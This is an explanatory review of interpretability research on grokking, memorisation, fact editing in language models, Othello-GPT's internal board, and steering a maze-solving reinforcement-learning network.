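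During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall because the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric algorithm, even for examples it had already memorised. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test loss dropped suddenly. The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had built the general algorithm.

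Weight decay favours the algorithm because the algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. The networks in this study did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, so weight decay isn't always necessary.

An experiment at the University of Maryland gives separate evidence that networks can discard what they memorised. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers included random errors in the training data, and the network at first memorised them. After grokking, it gave correct answers even to the training problems that had been supplied with wrong ones.

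The two measures can't forecast grokking, because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) did better with a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they predicted two new effects from it and confirmed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on a smaller dataset. In semi-grokking, delayed generalisation is only partial.

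Researchers assumed that a network trained past perfect accuracy on its training data had only memorised that data, and they acted on this assumption by stopping training early. The assumption fails only under certain conditions, and test accuracy alone was enough to reveal the failure. By looking inside the network, researchers also found an unforeseen trigonometric algorithm, although Power and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle. They also found that the network itself had not changed suddenly, as it had appeared to.

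### Clocks and pizzas

Small transformers do not always find this algorithm when they learn modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many do something else. The paper uses the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had discovered. The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it treated every position equally, the network learned another algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

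The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily.

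The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it was right 32.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

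With a single circle, the Pizza formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. Networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of learned attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The test for a circle was strict, which may have lowered these figures, but some networks clearly arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

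Zhong and colleagues contradicted the general idea, encouraged by several earlier studies, that networks reliably rediscover familiar algorithms. Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network still stands, so this is not a reversed claim. However, even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another that has learned the same task equally well.

### Where networks keep memorised examples

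To isolate memorisation, researchers often give some training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. Robert Baldock and colleagues (2021) used probes to find the earliest layer from which they could predict the network's answer. For mislabelled images this was one of the last few layers, and they concluded that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". Cory Stephenson and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, calls the inference reasonable because later layers specialise in the task and because memorising networks differ more from one another in those layers than generalising networks do. But a network may store the information it needs for an answer in layers well before the one where a probe can predict that answer.

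Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the conclusion by changing the weights. They trained image networks on data in which 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, then reset one layer at a time to its state earlier in training. Resetting the last layers had little effect, although it should have erased the memorised labels if those layers held them. The layers that mattered differed between networks, and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labelled images.

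In a second test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly 100 per cent of the wrong labels it had memorised. The layer wasn't trained on the mislabelled images after its reset, so the other layers must have held the information. If the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because the layer may have held them or retraining may have found a different solution.

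The result was clearer for individual neurons. Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons for an image one by one until the network changed its answer. (In these networks, a "neuron" was usually a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions.) This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. In both cases the important neurons were spread across several layers.

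They could also choose where memorisation happened, by keeping some neurons always active during training and reserving others for particular examples. When they switched off the reserved neurons after training on CIFAR10, accuracy on the memorised wrong labels fell from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent, while accuracy on test images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, mostly because the network now misclassified unusual or ambiguous images that it had also needed to memorise.

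The conclusion that networks memorise in their last layers has been reversed. Researchers may still find memorised items in particular neurons, and *SoK* (2023), a review, concluded that the evidence supports localisation, although there is no consensus on the details. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), the layers involved in memorisation differed among 12 language classification tasks.

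### Locating and editing facts

Language models also have to memorise facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where the model stores these facts using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle", then restored some activations from a normal run to see which ones brought the answer back.

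They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at one position and layer, the last token of the subject's name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

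They tested the hypothesis with an editing method called ROME, which treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The activations for "Space Needle" are the key, and the layer's weights convert this key into an output that carries facts about the Space Needle. ROME finds an output that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes the weights so that the key produces it, while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test, 99.8 per cent of ROME's edits succeeded. However, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, so ROME's score is only weak evidence of where the facts had been stored.

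Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing that layer. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the two measures should rise together. Their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

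Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could change them by editing a layer outside those ranges. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME may have worked too well for a fair test. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT2-XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts. Their evidence is limited to short English prompts and models of up to 6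 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. A later layer could then override what an earlier one contributed, or the reverse. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so they did not claim that each fact could be stored in only one place. Their evidence that these layers help recall facts also still holds, since causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model.

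The failed assumption was that finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. Hase and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, and earlier work shows that researchers held it, since many had edited a component to confirm that they had located the right one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites the result as a reason to test edits across the layers of Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, rather than rely on patching to choose the best layer.

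### Separating memorisation from reasoning

More recent work looks for memorisation in patterns across the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Earlier researchers had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. But each example depends on its own directions, so averaging over many examples largely removes this curvature. If each of 100 memorised examples has a curvature of 10 in its own direction and 0 in the other examples' directions, the average in each of those directions is only 0.1. If all 100 examples also share a direction in which each has a curvature of 1, the average in that direction is 1.

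Merullo and colleagues therefore expected general mechanisms to depend on directions with high average curvature and memorisation on flat ones. They split the MLP weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components and ranked them by curvature. In one layer, the flattest half responded 23.1 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text. These results supported their hypothesis, although they published the two together.

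When Merullo and colleagues removed the flat components, the model recited much less memorised text. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer factual questions using information in the prompt. They think arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use, whether or not the model memorised the question. A language model's arithmetic can therefore be more fragile than its logical reasoning, even though a small transformer can learn a general algorithm for addition.

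Merullo and colleagues agree with earlier work that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed. A study from November 2026 found facts distributed over many individually readable neurons. Curvature may also be better at detecting memorisation overall than at identifying particular items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applied a related measure, the curvature of the loss as the input changes, to image-generating models. When this curvature began to differ between training images and held-out images, the model was starting to memorise. But the measure could not show how often the model copied any particular training image.

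## The board inside Othello-GPT

A network can generalise to new inputs without representing the process that produced its data. A language model could predict the next move in a chess transcript using only correlations between moves, or it could compute where the pieces are. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, became the standard test case because researchers can compare its activations with the actual board at every move.

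### Surface statistics and world models

Sceptics expect a network trained on sequences to learn surface statistics, a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the data. They think such a network can predict well without a model of the world, but that its predictions may fail on inputs unlike its training data. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued on philosophical grounds that a system can't learn meaning from the form of text alone. William Merrill and colleagues later made a mathematical argument for such limits.

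Other researchers expect a network to develop a world model as it learns to predict well. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues found that a language model trained on chess moves predicted legal moves accurately and seemed to track the board, but they did not examine its activations.

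Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did so for Othello. They describe both positions but cite no prediction from either side about what a network trained on Othello would contain.

### Training on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the board from a list of moves requires tracking the changes made by each move.

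Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3", with nothing to indicate that E3 is next to E4. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check whether the network had memorised whole games, they trained another one without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

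They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4 per cent at the best layer, compared with 26.7 per cent for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got the error rate down to 1.7 per cent. On the random network they never got below 25.4 per cent, so the trained network, rather than the probes, must have done most of the computation needed to work out the board from the moves.

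Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing it. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They then took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted one error for each illegal move included and one for each legal move left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12.

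The edits worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised which moves usually follow on those boards, so this is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that it relies on surface statistics.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

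### Mine and theirs

The second conclusion was awkward for interpretability researchers, many of whom rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, so researchers can read the feature with a weighted sum of those activations. Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on addition modulo 113, wrote that a truly nonlinear board would have undermined many of his beliefs and made him more pessimistic about the field.

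In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) describes spending about 20 hours investigating the network that Li and colleagues had released. Using activation patching, he found a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same pattern with the colours reversed on even-numbered moves. He guessed that linear probes had failed because the players alternate, so he trained one using only positions where black was about to move. It was almost perfectly accurate. It also worked fairly well when white was about to move, provided he swapped the two colours in its predictions.

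Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. It predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it only has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

An example shows why the original labels hid this. Suppose that, for an occupied square, an activation m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A second activation, t, is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

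| Disc | Player to move | m | t | m + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A linear probe for "mine" or "theirs" only has to read m. A linear probe for colour computes a score am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black rows, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c has to be positive. The scores for the two white rows, −a + b + c and a − b + c, also add up to 2c, so c has to be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can take the absolute value of m + t, which is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned something like this.

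Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more thoroughly. At the best layer, linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were 75 per cent accurate, and nonlinear probes were 98.7 per cent accurate. Linear probes that classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty were 99.6 per cent accurate. The linear probe directions also made it simpler to edit the board inside the model. Adding the "mine" direction for a square at every layer turned an opponent's disc into the player's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 for no edit.

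Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and found nearly the same gap. Their linear probes were at most 75.8 per cent accurate with the old labels and 99.5 per cent with the new ones.

### Who predicted a linear representation

Nanda writes that he had expected a linear representation of simpler features, but took the success of the nonlinear edits as moderate evidence against it. He published this after he knew the answer, so it isn't a recorded prediction. He does quote a smaller prediction from his research notes, written before he trained the probe, suggesting that linear probes failed because the game is turn-based, but he had already seen the neuron that reversed its colours by then.

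A better candidate comes from Chris Olah, who led the work on curve detectors. Nanda reports learning of a separate discussion between Olah and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper. In Nanda's account, Olah pre-registered a prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

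On that account, Olah's prediction was confirmed. The evidence is second-hand, and Nanda gives neither the wording nor a probability. But he thanks Olah and Wattenberg for comments on his write-up, and Wattenberg later co-authored the follow-up paper, so a serious misreport seems unlikely. Wattenberg's view would count as a missed prediction only if he had recorded it too, and Nanda doesn't mention that he did.

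The published conclusion that the board representation is essentially nonlinear was later reversed. The measurements behind it were sound, since later probes for black and white failed in the same way. Li and colleagues went wrong by assuming the network would divide up the board as a human spectator does. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on the concept chosen. For example, a neuron that outputs the square of a distance represents the distance nonlinearly but the squared distance linearly.

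### Whether the finding holds in other networks

The reversal strengthened the main finding, but that finding combines several claims. A network can contain information about the board without using it, and it can use that information without having a coherent model of the game.

The evidence that Othello-GPT contains information about the board has held up well. Wong (2025) trained a smaller network on a six-by-six board. The network predicted legal moves 99.97 per cent of the time, and linear probes could again read the board from its activations.

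Chawla and colleagues varied the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. Linear probes could identify squares as mine, theirs or empty in every game. When one network learned two games, the researchers could edit its internal board in one game using probe directions learned from the other, nearly as effectively as with that game's own directions.

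In another variant, the researchers kept the rules but shuffled the names of the moves. The network learned the same arrangement under both naming schemes, but in different orientations. The probe directions for the two schemes at first looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

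Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, all of them predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Their activations also matched closely after being aligned with a linear map, which Yuan and Søgaard consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because they compared the final layers, which feed directly into the choice of move. Networks that predict the same moves might have similar activations in those layers whether or not they represent the board.

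Later work has also looked for structure underlying the separate probes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the observation that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a distinction that independent probes for each square don't capture.

### Whether the network uses the board

The edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues show that Othello-GPT uses its board representation, but not in every layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits mostly worked in the middle layers. Linear probes were about as accurate in the last two layers as anywhere else, but edits there had no effect on the predicted move, probably because the network had already used the board by then.

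Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with fewer layers. Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger networks, where the probes were roughly 91 per cent accurate. Editing the board in a one-layer network did not change its moves in the expected way, but a network with four layers and one head did respond to the edits.

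If Othello-GPT works out the legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find that, in the full-sized network, the moves often appeared first from about move 30, and more often as the game went on. They suggested that the network also has simpler circuits for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The network still uses the board late in the game, since editing its representation of the board after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

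### Many local rules

A programmer would compute an Othello board by updating it after each move. A transformer can't do this over a whole game, because it has a fixed number of layers and has to compute the board at every point in the list of moves at the same time. Nanda noted in 2023 that Othello-GPT computes the board within about five layers, and said he was very curious to know how.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) gave a partial answer, based on work in a research training programme that Nanda ran. The network seems to combine many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the result.

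The network uses similar rules to work out which moves are legal from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a particular move legal. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move could identify 75.2 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average and barely affected other moves. The effect may be small because Li and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which encourages backup circuits. The post presents a bag of heuristics as a best guess, without ruling out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

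This supports the sceptics less than it first appears to, because many of the heuristics in Othello-GPT compute the board and others then use it. Heuristics are close to what the sceptics mean by surface statistics, and in 2023 Nanda had contrasted the board representation with "a bunch of dumb heuristics" that would need less computation but be less accurate. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to describe neurons as rules, but it still summarises the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. None of this requires the network to consider future moves, since legality depends only on the present board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, argues that a chess engine does consider them.

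### Whether it has a coherent model of the game

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence for a coherent model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that gives each column a probability of one in seven on every move ignores the discs on the board. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the program's moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

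Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should allow some continuations after only one of them. They applied these tests to two networks from the original study, one trained on the random games and the other on games from human championships.

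| Test | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Treats identical boards alike | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Correct when it distinguishes two boards | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Share of real differences it detects | 1.00 | 0.27 |

A perfect model would score 1 on each test. The first test is strict because a pair of move lists fails if the network rejects even one of 30 sampled continuations. The third may also unfairly penalize the championship network, which learned to predict expert moves and so should give legal but foolish moves a very low probability.

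Another experiment avoids that problem by checking only whether the network's own moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks produced valid games every time. With one move in ten replaced, the network trained on random games still produced a valid game 97 per cent of the time, but the championship network did so only 5 per cent of the time.

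Vafa and colleagues report the same pattern in their other experiments, where networks trained on random data recovered more structure than those trained on real-world data. For Othello, the amount of data could also explain the difference, since the championship network learned from about 112,000 games and the other network from 20 million. The championship network's weakness was already partly visible in 2022, when even the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4 per cent of board squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the other network.

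Experiments with taxi routes show that accurate probes don't guarantee a coherent internal map. Transformers trained on directions through Manhattan almost always chose a valid next turn, and linear probes could identify the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. But when two routes reached the same intersection and had the same destination, even the best network treated them alike only half the time. A street map reconstructed from its directions contained physically impossible streets.

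A later test raises doubts about Othello networks too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks further on small artificial datasets in which the right answer depended only on the underlying state, such as the Othello board. A network that organises its knowledge around the board should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same board. The Othello networks instead tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal next moves.

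The 2025 result counts against treating the board representation as general knowledge of the game that the network can readily use for other purposes. It doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which concern what a network computes while predicting moves. The 2025 test concerns what a network originally trained only to predict moves carries over to a new task.

Othello-GPT therefore refutes the general claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary language models. The board contains everything that Othello-GPT needs for its only task, and Nanda estimated that representing it takes up about a quarter of the 512 numbers in the network's residual stream. He guessed that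 a language model would devote that much space to a world model only if it greatly improved predictions and the network was large enough to hold it.

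## A maze-solving network with predictions recorded in advance

Readers know only second-hand what Olah and Wattenberg expected to find in Othello-GPT. People's expectations are much better recorded for a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, and few interpretability findings have so full a record. In 2023, Alex Turner's team asked people to publish predictions about this network before seeing the team's results, and several replied with probabilities.

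### The network and the mouse

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so its output is a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel is roughly a map of where some pattern appears.

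The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and only one direct route connects any two squares. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. The network earned a reward only for reaching the cheese, and by the end of training it reached it in nearly every maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network still navigates competently but towards something its designers didn't intend. The team used the term "decision square" for the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner.

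Turner's team chose the network to test shard theory. According to this theory, reinforcement learning gives an agent several goals, or "shards", and each has more influence in situations like those where it led to reward. The main alternative was that the network had learned a single goal and pursued it everywhere.

### The questionnaire

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, published the questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), shortly before the first results. Team members had been writing down their predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias and to notice when something surprised them. Turner warned readers not to treat the announcement as evidence that the methods had worked. Published methods usually do work, because researchers are less likely to share null results, but he promised to publish whatever the team had found.

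One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least 75 per cent of random mazes, by editing a small share of the network's activations. Another asked people to divide their probability between a single learned goal that the network "plans" over, several goals that depend on context, and "something else weirder". Five people answered in public as follows, in per cent:

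| Commenter | Editing "not possible" | One goal | Several goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked to the team about its results | 75 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Expected signals to spread out from the cheese and the mouse | 7 | 0.5 | "depends on your definition" | 99 |
| Expected filters that push the mouse up and right | 15 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Expected the mouse to mill around near the corner | 20 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
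| Had studied a network trained on a related game | no answer | 80 | 15 | 5 |

The first commenter tried to answer as if unspoiled by the conversation with the team.

The commenters who answered 75 and 7 per cent were answering different questions, so their estimates are not directly comparable. The first had to judge whether editing would work in at least 75 per cent of mazes, and gave that requirement as a reason for doubt. The second answered an earlier wording of the question, which was only whether the team could send the mouse to a range of places. The commenters who answered 15 and 20 per cent also used the earlier wording.

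A sixth person was 80 per cent confident that editing would work in very small mazes, but 75 per cent confident that the team could not easily send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large ones.

### Subtracting the cheese

On 11 March 2023, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published the first results in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which described a way to make the mouse ignore cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and called the result the cheese vector. If a layer had only two activations, with values of 1 and 3 with cheese and 0 and 2 without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The real one has 32,768 numbers and comes from a layer about halfway through the network.

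The team computed the cheese vector with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it at every step. The mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse moved somewhat incoherently, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general. Adding the cheese vector rather than subtracting it did very little.

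Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location. If so, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same place, and it did. But the mouse didn't always behave exactly as it would in a maze without cheese, so this explanation is incomplete.

These results loosely fit the forecasts. Three commenters had given probabilities of 85 to 92 per cent that the team could at least halve how often the mouse reached the cheese without greatly reducing its visits to the corner. However, the team measured the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square, not how often the mouse reached it.

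Early in the project, Turner also gave a 60 per cent probability that the same kind of arithmetic could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35 per cent on 4 March, raised it to 65 per cent five days later, and published all three figures with the maze results. Researchers, including Turner, soon steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. This partly confirms the prediction, but changing what a model writes doesn't necessarily change its values.

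### Steering with one activation

Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected. Channel 55, a 16-by-16 grid of activations, was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. The team eventually found 11 of 128 channels that visibly tracked the cheese.

Turner guessed that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the mouse. He set a single activation in that channel to a large positive value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else. Turner had neglected to record a prediction before trying this, so the study has no advance forecast from him for its most striking result.

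The public did have a chance to predict something similar. Turner had asked whether something that influenced the network's decisions was stored in an obviously readable form, such as a positive activation marking where the mouse was "trying" to go. Four commenters gave probabilities of 50, 65, 90 and 90 per cent. The commenter who expected signals to spread through the maze answered 99 per cent if detecting the cheese counted, and 15 per cent if the question was about activations near the network's output. Channel 55 supports the higher numbers, but it doesn't settle whether detecting the cheese should count. A reader asked why the team described the channel as part of the mouse's motivation and not as its belief about where the cheese was. In a reply, the team treated changing the belief as one way of redirecting the motivation.

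The team checked what the 11 channels carry by replacing their activations with those from another maze, a form of activation patching. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an October paper with the same title as the March post, reports this test on 200 mazes. The replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else.

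The March version of this test had given a less clear result. Averaged over whole mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26 per cent when the cheese was in a different place and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, respectively. Turner wrote that he would have expected a stronger contrast if the team's account were correct, though the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

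### Whether steering met the 75 per cent bar

Steering worked reliably for targets in the upper right of the maze and less well elsewhere. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top left 50 per cent of the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent.

Mini and colleagues measured steering more carefully, but their measure does not answer the question. For each target square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the mouse would make each correct move along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 across all squares when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are not success rates. A mouse with a 0.695 chance of making each correct move would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 3 per cent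 of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

The paper also shows that steering gets harder the farther the target is from the route to the top-right corner, and the larger the maze is. In March the team had suggested, from one example, that a larger maze might make steering easier. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the team didn't find.

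These figures don't show that the team met the 75 per cent bar. It probably did if a few places near the mouse's usual route count as "a range of maze destinations", and probably didn't if the mouse has to reach any chosen square. Editing could send the mouse to several places but not reliably to most of the maze, so the commenters who answered 75 per cent and 7 per cent may both have been right.

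The predictions about the share of activations are easier to judge. One activation is about 0.003 per cent of the 32,768 in that layer, and 11 are about 0.03 per cent. None of the commenters who answered gave more than a 40 per cent chance that changing 0.01 per cent of activations would be enough to steer the network. Where steering worked, it took a smaller edit than most people expected.

### A surprise that proved to be an artifact

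The team also looked for features of a maze that predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese. In March it used logistic regression, which gives each feature a coefficient, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. With four features, the regression was right in 83.3 per cent of mazes it hadn't seen. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right in 69.1 per cent of them.

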